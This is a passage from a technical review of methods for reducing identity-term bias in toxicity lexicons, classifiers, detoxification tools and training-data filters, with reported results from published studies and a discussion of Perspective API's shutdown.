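A phrase can have a sensible score even when its individual words do not. Garg and colleagues point out that "black power" and "white power" mean very different things. A lexicon that scores only single words gives both phrases the same score unless "black" and "white" have different scores, which would then apply to every other use of those words.

But scoring a harmless phrase separately raises the toxicity score of the word on its own. Suppose 100 of the 271 harmless comments with "gay" contain "gay marriage", as do 8 of the 368 toxic ones. The phrase scores 0.43, so a moderator can stop flagging it. The other 171 harmless comments and 360 toxic ones then determine the score for "gay" on its own, which rises from 0.93 to 0.95. "I am a gay man" now scores slightly higher than before, unless "gay man" also gets an entry. Phrases therefore work best combined with deletion,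 where the lexicon drops the bare word and keeps only the hostile phrases that contain it.

### Balancing a classifier's training data

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers developed the methods in this part and the next three, mostly for networks much smaller than today's language models. They are still useful for understanding what each kind of repair does.

Adding ordinary text makes more sense for a classifier than for a lexicon, because a classifier can learn from the words around an identity term. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data as non-toxic examples. When they labelled 1,000 of these as a check, 99.5% were non-toxic. For each of the most affected terms, they added enough passages to bring its toxic share down to the average. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, since their network could otherwise learn that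 short comments with "gay" are toxic. By the calculation above, the six terms with scores well above 0.5 would need about 4,600 additions in total. This is very close to the 4,620 used, but partly by luck, because the published percentages are rounded.

The researchers trained each version of the network ten times. They added 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data of a control version, to test whether any improvement came simply from having more harmless text.

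| | Original | Passages with identity terms | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

The false positive equality difference, which measures how much false positive rates vary between terms, fell by 29%. If the figures are sums over all ten runs, a term's rate still differed from the overall rate by about 11 percentage points on average, down from 15. The control shows that the choice of passages caused the improvement, but most of the bias remained.

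AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001, but that doesn't rule out a larger loss on comments containing identity terms. "Gay" appears in about 160 of the 31,866 test comments, so the classifier could have become much worse at judging them without changing the overall AUC by much. The higher AUC on template sentences is better evidence that the classifier did not become much worse at judging these comments.

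### Swapping identity terms

Another approach is to copy each training comment, replace its identity terms and keep the label. "He" and "she" then appear equally often in toxic comments, so neither word helps the classifier predict the label.

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried this on the sexist tweets from the Waseem and Hovy collection. Classifiers trained on these tweets labeled "You are a good woman" as sexist. Park and colleagues also tried two other repairs. One replaced the network's word embeddings with a version from which other researchers had removed gender stereotypes. The other, fine-tuning, trained the network first on the larger Founta dataset and then on the sexist tweets. They tested the resulting classifiers on 576 pairs of template sentences that differed only in gender. The last two columns give the difference in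 error rates between male and female sentences.

| Repair to one of the networks | AUC on original tweets | AUC on templates | Gap in missed abuse | Gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.887 | 0.633 | 0.301 | 0.254 |
| New embeddings | 0.882 | 0.658 | 0.274 | 0.270 |
| Swapping | 0.879 | 0.657 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| Swapping and new embeddings | 0.873 | 0.667 | 0.006 | 0.027 |
| All three repairs | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.081 | 0.059 |

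Swapping accounted for most of the reduction in bias, while the new embeddings did little on their own. After swapping, the classifier treated men and women almost equally but was still inaccurate for both. Its AUC on the templates was only 0.657, even though the sentences used obvious words like "disgusting" and "nice". Part of the reason is that the training labels marked only sexism, which gave the network little training signal for other insults. Training on the Founta data first helped with this but caused the largest drop in performance on the original tweets.

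Some of that loss may not matter, because the original test tweets have the same bias as the training tweets. A classifier that stops treating "woman" as a sign of toxicity will score lower on them. The choice of dataset mattered more than any repair. Networks trained only on the Founta data had false positive gaps of at most 0.045 without any repair.

#### More groups, and a penalty on differences

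Swapping worked less well with many identity terms. Garg and colleagues tried three methods with 35 terms on Wikipedia comments. One added swapped copies to the training data. A second, which they call blindness, replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. The third, counterfactual logit pairing, penalised the network whenever a swap changed its output:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (average of |g(x) − g(x′)|)

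Here g is the classifier's output as log-odds, x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with different identity terms, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows some of the resulting toxicity probabilities for λ = 5.

| Sentence | No repair | Swapped copies | Placeholder | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
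| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Replacing identity terms with a placeholder makes the scores equal, but all of them are too high. The classifier learns to associate the placeholder with the toxicity of comments about the most attacked groups, so it now flags the sentence about straight people too. Logit pairing gives sensible scores. Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

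Although the AUC stayed stable, the classifier with logit pairing missed more of the toxic comments that mentioned an identity term. It missed 83 that the original classifier had caught, and caught only 20 that the original had missed. Garg and colleagues judged that the particular group mattered in 27 of the 83, as in "That's so gay". A classifier that has to give this sentence the same score as "That's so straight" will probably miss it. They tried to avoid the problem by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but the network still learned to treat the terms as interchangeable in all comments. This is some of the clearest evidence for the objection that treating identity terms more fairly makes a classifier miss more hateful comments.

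The benefit also hardly extends to terms outside the training list, for which the average change in score after a swap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The list therefore has to be long. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings to find more pairs to swap and reports less change after swaps on two tasks.

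### Penalising reliance on identity terms

Kennedy and colleagues wanted a classifier that could still use a group's name, but only together with the words around it. They added a penalty to BERT's training:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The penalty is a sum over the identity words in a comment, and φ(w) is the effect of deleting word w on the score, averaged over many versions of the neighbouring text. A word that raises the score in any context gets a large φ and a large penalty, while a word that affects the score only next to "deport" has a small average effect and so gets little penalty.

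| BERT on Gab posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy on newspaper texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 77.8 |
| Identity words removed | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 89.8 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

The comparison between the second and fourth rows is the best evidence against the objection. Both versions do equally well on newspaper texts, but the version with the penalty catches 69% of hateful posts, compared with 60% for the version without the words, a difference of about 35 posts out of 372. The strong penalty lowers precision on Gab, though. The small gains over the unrepaired version are less certain, because that version's recall varied by about 7 points between training runs.

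On the Stormfront sentences, the choice of method made little difference. The unrepaired classifier already scored 92.3% on newspaper texts, and the strong penalty raised this to 95.4%. Removing the words lowered F1 on the Stormfront sentences by less than a point.

The penalty also changed which words most influenced the classifier trained on Gab. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by average effect, and words such as "poisoned" and "infection" rose. "Mosques", which wasn't on the list of penalised words, fell only 260 places.

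#### Using the name as a clue

Zhao and colleagues argue that relying less on group names loses useful evidence. When a comment contained an identity term, they instead gave BERT an extra input, a score from a standard program for how subjective the comment was. They reasoned that opinions about a group are more likely to be hateful than statements of fact. Average F1 rose on all four of their datasets, but by at most 1.4 points and by only 0.1 on the Wikipedia comments, where false positives fell from 750 to 738. Results varied between training runs by about as much as these gains or more.

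The idea also has a weakness, because kind opinions are subjective too. One commenter hoped an event wouldn't lead to hatred of Muslims, and the classifier flagged the comment, which had a subjectivity score of 0.9. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty did worse than plain BERT on the Wikipedia comments in this study, with an F1 of 75.5 against 76.8, so its advantage on Gab may not carry over to larger and more ordinary datasets.

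Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained a network to predict both whether a comment was toxic and which groups it mentioned, in the hope that it would learn to separate the two. They also tripled the training weight of harmless comments that mentioned a group. On 1.8 million comments from CivilComments, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.59, compared with 0.84 and 0.55 for a similar network that predicted only toxicity. BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless comments that mention a group get higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that don't, rose by about 5% to 7% for gay people, Black people, Muslims and Jews. So reducing false positives doesn't always mean missing more abuse. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the second task rather than the extra weight.

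### Automated debiasing and relabelling

The methods described so far need a list of identity terms. Zhou and colleagues also tested general methods that other researchers had developed for different language tasks.

In debiased training, the developer trains the main classifier alongside a simple one that sees only the suspicious words. The simple classifier accounts for what those words can predict, which pushes the main one to learn from other features. The developer discards the simple classifier after training. In data filtering, the other approach, the developer trains the classifier on only a third of the tweets. One version keeps the tweets that are hard for a model to classify, on the theory that easy tweets contain the crudest clues.

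| Method | F1 on all tweets | Harmless tweets flagged: neutral names | Harmless tweets flagged: swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92.3 | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Debiased training, swear words only | 85.6 | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Debiased training, all three categories | 86.9 | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| Random third of the tweets | 92.2 | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 92.6 | 6.3% | 62.0% |

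Debiased training reduced false positives for swear words, but it lowered F1 by 5 to 7 points and slightly worsened the results for neutral names. Keeping the hardest tweets improved the results for neutral names without lowering F1, but it barely changed the results for swear words. All the methods also did badly on a separate test of insults without swear words, such as a claim that French people smell.

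Zhou and colleagues then tried correcting the labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in African American English as white-aligned English. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. This affected 954 tweets, or 12% of the toxic tweets in that dialect. When they checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84%.

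Relabelling the training data reduced the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the classifier flagged from 16.8% to 12.7%, a larger drop than any automated method achieved. Among tweets by people who had reported their race, the share flagged fell from 12.6% to 10.6% for African American authors and from 7.2% to 6.9% for white authors. F1 fell by 0.7 points, but some of the test labels presumably have the same errors as the original training labels, so part of that loss may come from correct predictions being scored as wrong.

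Changing about 1% of the dataset's labels reduced bias more than elaborate training methods did. A real project should use people who know the dialect, though, and Zhou and colleagues warn against relying on GPT-3 for this. The rewriting method doesn't work for identity terms, because replacing the name of a minority group with that of a majority group changes the sentence's meaning. Relabelling for these terms means asking raters from the group concerned, which helped with all four terms that Goyal and colleagues examined.

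### Recent comparisons find no general winner

Most early studies tested their own method on one or two measures of bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for training BERT on CivilComments, using several measures of bias for race, gender and religion. No method improved every measure.

| BERT, comments about Black or white people | No repair | Balancing | Swapping |
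|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Gap in false positives between the groups | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Gap in missed toxic comments | 10.0 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Average change in score after a swap | 3.2 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

Swapping made the classifier give the same score whichever group a comment names, as intended, but it also made the gaps in errors between groups much larger on real comments. Both results make sense because people write different things about different groups, and ignoring the name doesn't remove these differences. A developer who checked only the last row would think swapping had worked and miss the larger gaps in errors.

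Wang and colleagues got better results by penalizing the classifier for relying on identity terms, much as Kennedy and colleagues did. These penalties consistently reduced the gap in missed toxic comments, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. However, Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each measure of bias, so a single version of the classifier may not achieve all of the good results.

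They also found a practical way to choose predictions for human review. They ranked 4,000 predictions by how strongly the language model Qwen3-4B had relied on an identity term. Swapping the term changed the score by an average of 5 percentage points in the top half and 0.1 in the bottom half. Asking the model whether its predictions were biased worked badly. It flagged only 86, and their scores changed less than the others when the term was swapped.

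#### Reweighting

Surana tested two methods that give small groups more influence in training. Reweighting multiplies each comment's weight by N/(G·n), where N is the number of comments, G is the number of groups and n is the size of the comment's group. Toxic and non-toxic comments about the same people count as separate groups. A cap of 50 keeps rare groups from dominating. The table shows results before and after reweighting. BNSP AUC is low when toxic comments about a group score below harmless comments that mention no group. The calibration gap is the group's expected calibration error minus the error for comments that mention no group.

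| Group mentioned | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.780 → 0.884 | 0.948 → 0.830 | 0.077 → 0.232 |
| Christians | 0.912 → 0.972 | 0.951 → 0.831 | 0.032 → 0.049 |
| Women | 0.880 → 0.940 | 0.954 → 0.852 | 0.029 → 0.069 |
| Muslims | 0.823 → 0.910 | – | 0.061 → 0.092 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.801 → 0.917 | – | 0.087 → 0.153 |

Reweighting raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups in the study, so harmless comments about them less often outscored toxic comments about other things. But BNSP AUC fell wherever Surana could measure it. A toxic comment about Christians outscored a random harmless comment that mentioned no group 95% of the time before reweighting and 83% of the time afterwards. Garg and colleagues found the same trade-off between false positives and missed abuse.

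The probabilities also became less reliable. Most harmless comments about these groups got lower scores, but a few got extremely high ones. The original classifier scored no harmless comments about gay or lesbian people above 0.99, while the reweighted one scored 4.3% of them that high. A site that automatically deletes only near-certain cases would start deleting these comments.

The groups are small, with 83 to 566 test comments each. The 4.3% is probably four comments. The increase in the calibration gap for white people is too large to be due to chance, but the increase for Muslims could be due to chance.

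The second method, group DRO, gives more weight during training to whichever group the classifier currently handles worst. It nearly closed the calibration gaps, but only by making the probabilities unreliable for all comments. The error for comments that mention no group rose from 0.010 to 0.118.

Adjusting a finished classifier didn't help much either. Setting a separate threshold for each group barely changed the higher error rate for comments about white people and raised the one for comments about Muslims. Sending a person the 30% of comments that the original classifier was least certain about cut its error rate on the remaining comments from 5.35% to 0.75%. But at least 14% of the remaining decisions on comments about white people were still wrong, because the classifier made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

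### Changing a language model's instructions

Developers who use a prompted language model can change its instructions instead of retraining it, and trying an extra instruction takes very little work. Wang and colleagues told Qwen3-4B in the prompt to be fair. For religion, the measure of how much false positive rates differed between groups fell from 21.1 to 4.7, and accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.5%. Some other measures got worse, including the differences in accuracy between religions.

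Better instructions did less to reduce missed abuse, which is the larger problem in the current models that Wang and Song tested. Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt barely narrowed Hy4's gap for women. DeepSeek's excess of missed hate against women fell from 4.4 to 2.6 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance. With the definition, Hy4 also missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, and the reason given in its output was that the definition didn't list immigrants. A definition should therefore name every group that a site wants to protect, although Wang and Song didn't test whether that would be enough.

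Using confidence scores to send uncertain cases to a person wouldn't close the gap, because the models reported about the same confidence in their mistakes about women as in their mistakes about other groups. For MiniMax, 84% of all mistakes had a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

### Which repair to try

The right fix depends on how the lexicon fails. A developer should first set aside labelled harmless and hateful comments about each identity group, then count the harmless comments flagged and the hateful ones missed, before and after the change.

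| Failure | Repair to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A lexicon gives a neutral group name a high score | Delete the name and keep slurs in their own category | Hateful comments without slurs or insults |
| A rare identity term has an extreme score in either direction | Delete it, or collect more comments that contain it | Whether the score still depends on a few comments |
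| A harmless phrase gets flagged because of one word | Score the phrase separately | Whether the score of the remaining word has risen |
| A classifier flags short, harmless statements about a group | Add harmless comments with the group's name, matched for length | Real comments as well as templates |
| A classifier flags a name whatever the context | Penalise its reliance on the name | Missed abuse, and related words that aren't on the list |
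| Scores change when one group's name replaces another's | Penalise the change, starting with a weak penalty | Insults that depend on the group, and error rates on real comments |
| A classifier flags harmless comments in a dialect | Relabel the training data with people who know the dialect | Results on comments by its speakers |
| A prompted model flags too many harmless comments about some groups | Add an instruction to be fair | Missed hate against the same groups |
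| A prompted model misses hate against one group | Name every protected group in the definition, and have people review a sample of what it lets through | Groups that the definition leaves out |
| Probabilities are unreliable for one group after a repair | Weaken the repair, or stop deleting that group's comments automatically | Harmless comments with scores near 1 |

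## Using word scores in classifiers, rewriting tools and data filters

The harm a wrong score does depends on how people or programs use it. A moderator who looks up words by hand loses only a few seconds to a high score for "hardcore". But a program that discards every web page containing a listed word also removes long, harmless pages without anyone reading them first.

### Steering a classifier towards offensive words

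Alavi and colleagues built their lexicon to help BERT-based classifiers. Each BERT layer updates every token's representation by mixing in information from the other tokens, and attention weights determine how much comes from each. The softmax function calculates these weights by raising e to the power of each token's attention score and dividing each result by their total. Adding 1 to a token's attention score therefore makes its weight about 2.7 times as large relative to the others.

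Texts differ in length, so programs fill up the shorter ones with blank tokens. A list of numbers called the attention mask, with 1 for each real token and 0 for each blank, makes BERT ignore the blanks:

attention weights = softmax( attention scores − 10,000 × (1 − mask) )

A blank loses 10,000 from its attention score, which reduces its weight to practically zero. A real token loses nothing.

For English, Alavi and colleagues replaced the 1 with 1 plus the token's offensiveness score, so that BERT would take more information from "idiots" (1.88) than from "airport" (1.25). They trained three classifiers from earlier competitions with and without this change and tested them on 860 tweets from OLID, 240 of them offensive. The table converts their percentages into counts.

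| Classifier | Offensive tweets caught | Acceptable tweets flagged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI | 171 → 170 | 49 → 45 | 0.825 → 0.828 |
| KUISAIL | 153 → 167 | 29 → 43 | 0.818 → 0.825 |
| Kungfupanda | 173 → 180 | 61 → 54 | 0.814 → 0.834 |

The gains in F1 range from 0.3 to 2.0 points. The number of tweets KUISAIL classified correctly did not change, because it caught 14 more offensive tweets but also wrongly flagged 14 more acceptable ones. Kungfupanda corrected 32 of its old mistakes and made 18 new ones. If the scores had no effect and each of those 50 changes were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time, and this was the best of three results.

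Alavi and colleagues trace two of the 18 new mistakes to particular words. One is the tweet that admiringly calls a quotation "hardcore". The other describes Aafia Siddiqui as a convicted terrorist whom many people hail as the daughter of Pakistan, and the researchers attribute this mistake to the high scores of "convicted terrorist", "daughter" and "#Pakistan". If they are right, the country's name helped to get an acceptable tweet flagged. They don't report testing the explanation by lowering these scores and running the classifier again. One of the corrected mistakes also fits the explanation badly. That tweet praised a wrestler and mentioned "giant boobs" and "fake booty", and extra attention to those words should have made the classifier more likely to flag it.

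#### What the printed equation would do

Taken literally, the equation has a far stronger effect than Alavi and colleagues intended. With a mask of 1 + s, the term −10,000 × (1 − mask) becomes +10,000 × s, which adds 8,843 to the attention score of "idiots" and 8,352 to that of "sucks". The difference of 491 would multiply the attention weight of "idiots" relative to "sucks" by e^491. Even the small difference between "pig" (0.8044) and "cows" (0.8043) would multiply their relative weight by 2.7. Nearly all the attention in every layer would go to the highest-scoring token in the tweet, even in tweets with no offensive words.

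A plain BERT classifier such as NULI would then have little information beyond one word per tweet and could hardly reach an F1 of 0.83, so the program that Alavi and colleagues ran probably did something else. It may have stored the mask as whole numbers, which would turn 1.88 back into 1 and leave the scores with no effect. This is only an inference from the printed equation, but it would fit both the small English gains and their report that the same change made no difference in Persian.

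A safer test of the idea is to add the offensiveness score directly to the attention score, without the 10,000. "Idiots" would then gain about 1.9 times as much weight as "airport", and BERT could still use the rest of the sentence.

#### The Persian result

For Persian, Alavi and colleagues set the mask to 1 for tokens with a score of at least 0.6 and to 0 for all others, so the network could attend only to tokens at least 1.5 times as common in offensive text as in non-offensive text. In five-fold cross-validation, average macro F1 for five networks rose from 0.75–0.76 to 0.83–0.86, a gain of 7.9 to 9.9 points.

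These gains are probably inflated, because the word scores came from the whole dataset, including the test texts. Suppose a test text contains the name of a small town that appears nowhere else in the dataset. With plain counts and equally large classes, add-one smoothing gives the name a score of 2/3 if the text is offensive and 1/3 if it is acceptable, so the mask shows the name only if the text is offensive. A network can then learn that a visible rare word indicates an offensive text, without learning anything about the word itself. TF-IDF weights would change the exact scores, but each test text would still shift the scores of its words towards its own label.

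The labels are also a problem because they began as matches with a list of swear words. Hiding all but the strongly offensive tokens suits such labels particularly well, and it might work less well on texts that people labelled from scratch. Alavi and colleagues also chose the cutoff of 0.6 by comparing results, which tends to favour the method slightly.

A fair test would recompute the scores in each round using only the four training parts. Without that test, the English results are better evidence, and they show little or no gain.

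The Persian method also makes wrong scores more harmful. The word for "weak woman" scored below the cutoff, so the mask hid it, and the network failed to flag the hateful comment that contained it. An identity term with a high score would instead stay visible while the words around it were hidden. With the Wikipedia scores, "gay" might be the only visible word in "I am a gay man".

Word scores do less damage when a program uses them only in doubtful cases. In the gaming-chat system by Guragain and colleagues, for example, the scores could affect only the roughly 6% of messages on which two neural classifiers disagreed.

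### Rewriting toxic sentences

Detoxification programs rewrite a toxic sentence so that it keeps its meaning but loses the toxicity. condBERT, which *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021) introduced for English, does this one word at a time. Dementieva and colleagues adapted it to Russian, where it works like this:

1. A logistic regression learns a toxicity weight for each word, in this case from 163,187 labelled posts.
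2. The program blanks out every word in the sentence whose weight is above a threshold.
3. BERT suggests words for each blank, based on the rest of the sentence.
4. The program lowers the probability of suggestions that have high toxicity weights themselves.
5. It fills the blank with the best remaining suggestion, which can be several words long.

A word's weight therefore decides both whether the word gets removed and whether it can appear as a replacement.

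Dementieva and colleagues tested condBERT on 10,000 toxic sentences. They compared it with deleting every word that appears on a handmade list, and with detoxGPT, a language model they trained on 200 rewritten sentences. They used a separate classifier to check whether the results were still toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so natural sentences usually have low values.

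| Method | Judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 1.00 | 146 |
| Deleting listed words | 27% | 0.96 | 264 |
| condBERT, best version | 66% | 0.86 | 210 |
| detoxGPT, largest version | 61% | 0.77 | 37 |

condBERT removed much more toxicity than deletion did, but its sentences were often clumsy. It turned "I'm adding you to the list of buttheads" into "I'm adding you to the list of to". Deletion has a different weakness. One writer threatened to kill his daughter with a stick if she dressed a certain way, and deleting the swear word left the threat intact. condBERT can also leave the offensive meaning in place. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) prints a condBERT rewrite that still says nobody has time "to pick all that cotton", apparently a racist allusion made entirely of ordinary words.

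A later comparison was less favourable to condBERT. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, tested it on 600 sentences in each of nine languages. They scored each rewritten sentence from 0 to 1 on non-toxicity, similarity to the original and closeness to a human rewrite, then multiplied the three scores. The table shows the average product for some of the methods and languages.

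| Method | All nine languages | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.126 | 0.061 | 0.090 | 0.294 | 0.069 |
| condBERT | 0.213 | 0.278 | 0.347 | 0.337 | 0.067 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.302 | 0.447 | 0.319 | 0.456 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4 with an explanation and a similar example | 0.331 | 0.326 | 0.447 | 0.339 | 0.117 |
| Human rewrites | 0.608 | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.695 | 0.201 |

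Deleting listed words beat condBERT in every language except Spanish, and scored close to GPT-4 on average. But the test favors deletion because it covers vulgar language and leaves out deep insults and hatred of groups. Its similarity measure also compares characters, which gives higher scores to methods that leave most of a sentence unchanged.

More recent systems use a lexicon to guide a language model. Lai-Lopez and colleagues did this for a 2025 competition in 15 languages. Their program put tags around every word that appeared in a toxicity lexicon and instructed a model with 3.7 billion parameters to pay special attention to those words. A classifier then checked the result, and the program sent it back for a second attempt if the estimated probability of toxicity was above 0.5.

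The system came ninth with a combined score of 0.612. The lexicon's contribution is hard to judge because the earlier versions used for comparison had other models, and the final version was scored with a different measure of fluency. An earlier lexicon-guided version scored 0.417 in English, below the 0.495 of a baseline that translates sentences into English, rewrites them and translates them back. This version removed more toxicity than the baseline but lost more of the meaning.

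The final system's results also varied by language. The competition's classifier labelled 92% of the English rewrites non-toxic but only 28% of the Chinese ones. The system changed "You're an idiot" to "You're wrong", which is sensible, but it sometimes produced "Please be kind" whatever the original sentence was about.

These tests used only toxic sentences, so they don't show what the programs do to harmless ones. This matters for identity terms, because the logistic regression that Kennedy and colleagues trained on Gab gave high weights to words such as "muslim". A version of condBERT with those weights might blank out "muslim" in "my muslim neighbour" and fill in "new". Its penalty on replacements would also make it unlikely to put the word back. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues recommend offering rewrites as suggestions, which would limit the harm because the writer could reject a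 bad one.

### Filtering training text for language models

Some developers have used word lists to remove offensive text from the billions of web pages they train language models on. The best-documented example is C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that Google used to train its T5 models. Its makers discarded every page that contained any word from LDNOOBW, a list first made to keep obscene words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

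Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this step to find out what the list had removed.

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the discarded pages were more than three times as long as the others. A rule that a single word can trigger tends to remove longer pages. If a listed word turns up by chance once in 10,000 tokens, the probability that a page contains one is 4% for a page of 400 tokens and 13% for a page of 1,400.

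Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by their vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the pages in the other 69% may still have contained slurs or abuse.

Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. Dodge and colleagues read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to remove. With only 50 pages, the true figure for "gay" could be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

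The gap between dialects was even larger. The list removed 42% of the pages that a program identified as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may have treated some slang on the list as a sign of a dialect, which would exaggerate the gap. African American English would be scarce in C4 even without the list. It makes up 0.07% of the final pages, and the removal rates imply that its share would otherwise be only about 0.11%.

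Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text. They expect models trained on the filtered text to work less well for people whose writing the list removes, but they didn't test this by training models with and without the list.

#### What detoxification did to GPT-2

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, provide related evidence. They took GPT-2, an early language model, and made it less toxic in four ways:

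- They trained it further on non-toxic comments.
- They used a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal state while it generated text.
- They combined its predictions with those of a second, smaller model.
- They generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

All four of these methods depend on the toxicity labels in CivilComments, although none uses a word list. In that dataset, comments about gay people are labeled toxic far more often than comments in general.

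Xu and colleagues then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, where higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting the text. The method that adjusts the model's internal state multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities. Some increase was likely anyway, because the training data consisted of comments rather than tweets.

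For dialect, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, so a difference in topic can't explain the results. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. With the second model at its strongest setting, the ratio rose to almost 400. That setting is extreme, but the gap also grew at milder settings and with the other methods.

Crowd workers also compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. The detoxified models produced less toxic text than the original but changed the subject more often, especially when the tweet was in African American English. GPT-2 is much smaller than current models, so the sizes of these effects may be different now. The cause could still apply, because any method that learns from these labels can learn to avoid identity terms and dialects along with abuse.

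#### Filters that don't use word lists

One alternative is to block web addresses instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a collection that uses a list of about 3.7 million adult sites and pages originally meant for school internet filters. A medical page that mentions sex is unaffected unless its address is listed. But the list also includes several social networks because some of their users post adult content, so it can remove a lot of ordinary conversation.

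Developers have also filtered text with toxicity classifiers. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data, and report that Google and DeepMind have done so. A classifier takes some context into account, but Perspective also overrates the toxicity of harmless text about minorities, so switching from word scores to a classifier doesn't remove the bias.

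LDNOOBW does much less harm as a search tool, as in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, because a person can read the results before deciding what to delete.

### Measuring toxicity without Perspective

Many researchers who didn't want to build a lexicon or a classifier used Perspective, which had been free since 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, writes in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and that it won't help users move to another one.

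Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen of them were critiques, and the others used it as follows.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing toxicity classifiers | 83 |
| Testing language models | 61 |
| Studying online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to score new comments or repeat old measurements. Repeating them was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark.

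Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers can compare new classifiers against these fixed scores, but the archive has no scores for comments outside it. The team also warns against treating the scores as the truth. Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic, so a Perspective score, like an offensiveness score, is based on a far higher base rate of toxicity than most sites have.

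Some researchers filtered training data with Perspective and then used Perspective to test the resulting model, which made the tool's mistakes harder to notice. If Perspective wrongly treats a friendly greeting in African American English as toxic, the filter removes such greetings, and the model then scores better on the test for avoiding them. A lexicon would cause the same problem if a developer used it both to filter the data and to grade the model.

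None of the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues examined solves all these problems. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's own datasets and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind it can change without notice. Guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text, can take a written definition of what to flag, but their results depend on who writes it. For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or a calibrated classifier that researchers can download and keep.

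They argue for a publicly governed replacement, so their paper concentrates on Perspective's faults. They acknowledge that these faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about its tool than its competitors did about theirs.

### Harm without offensive words

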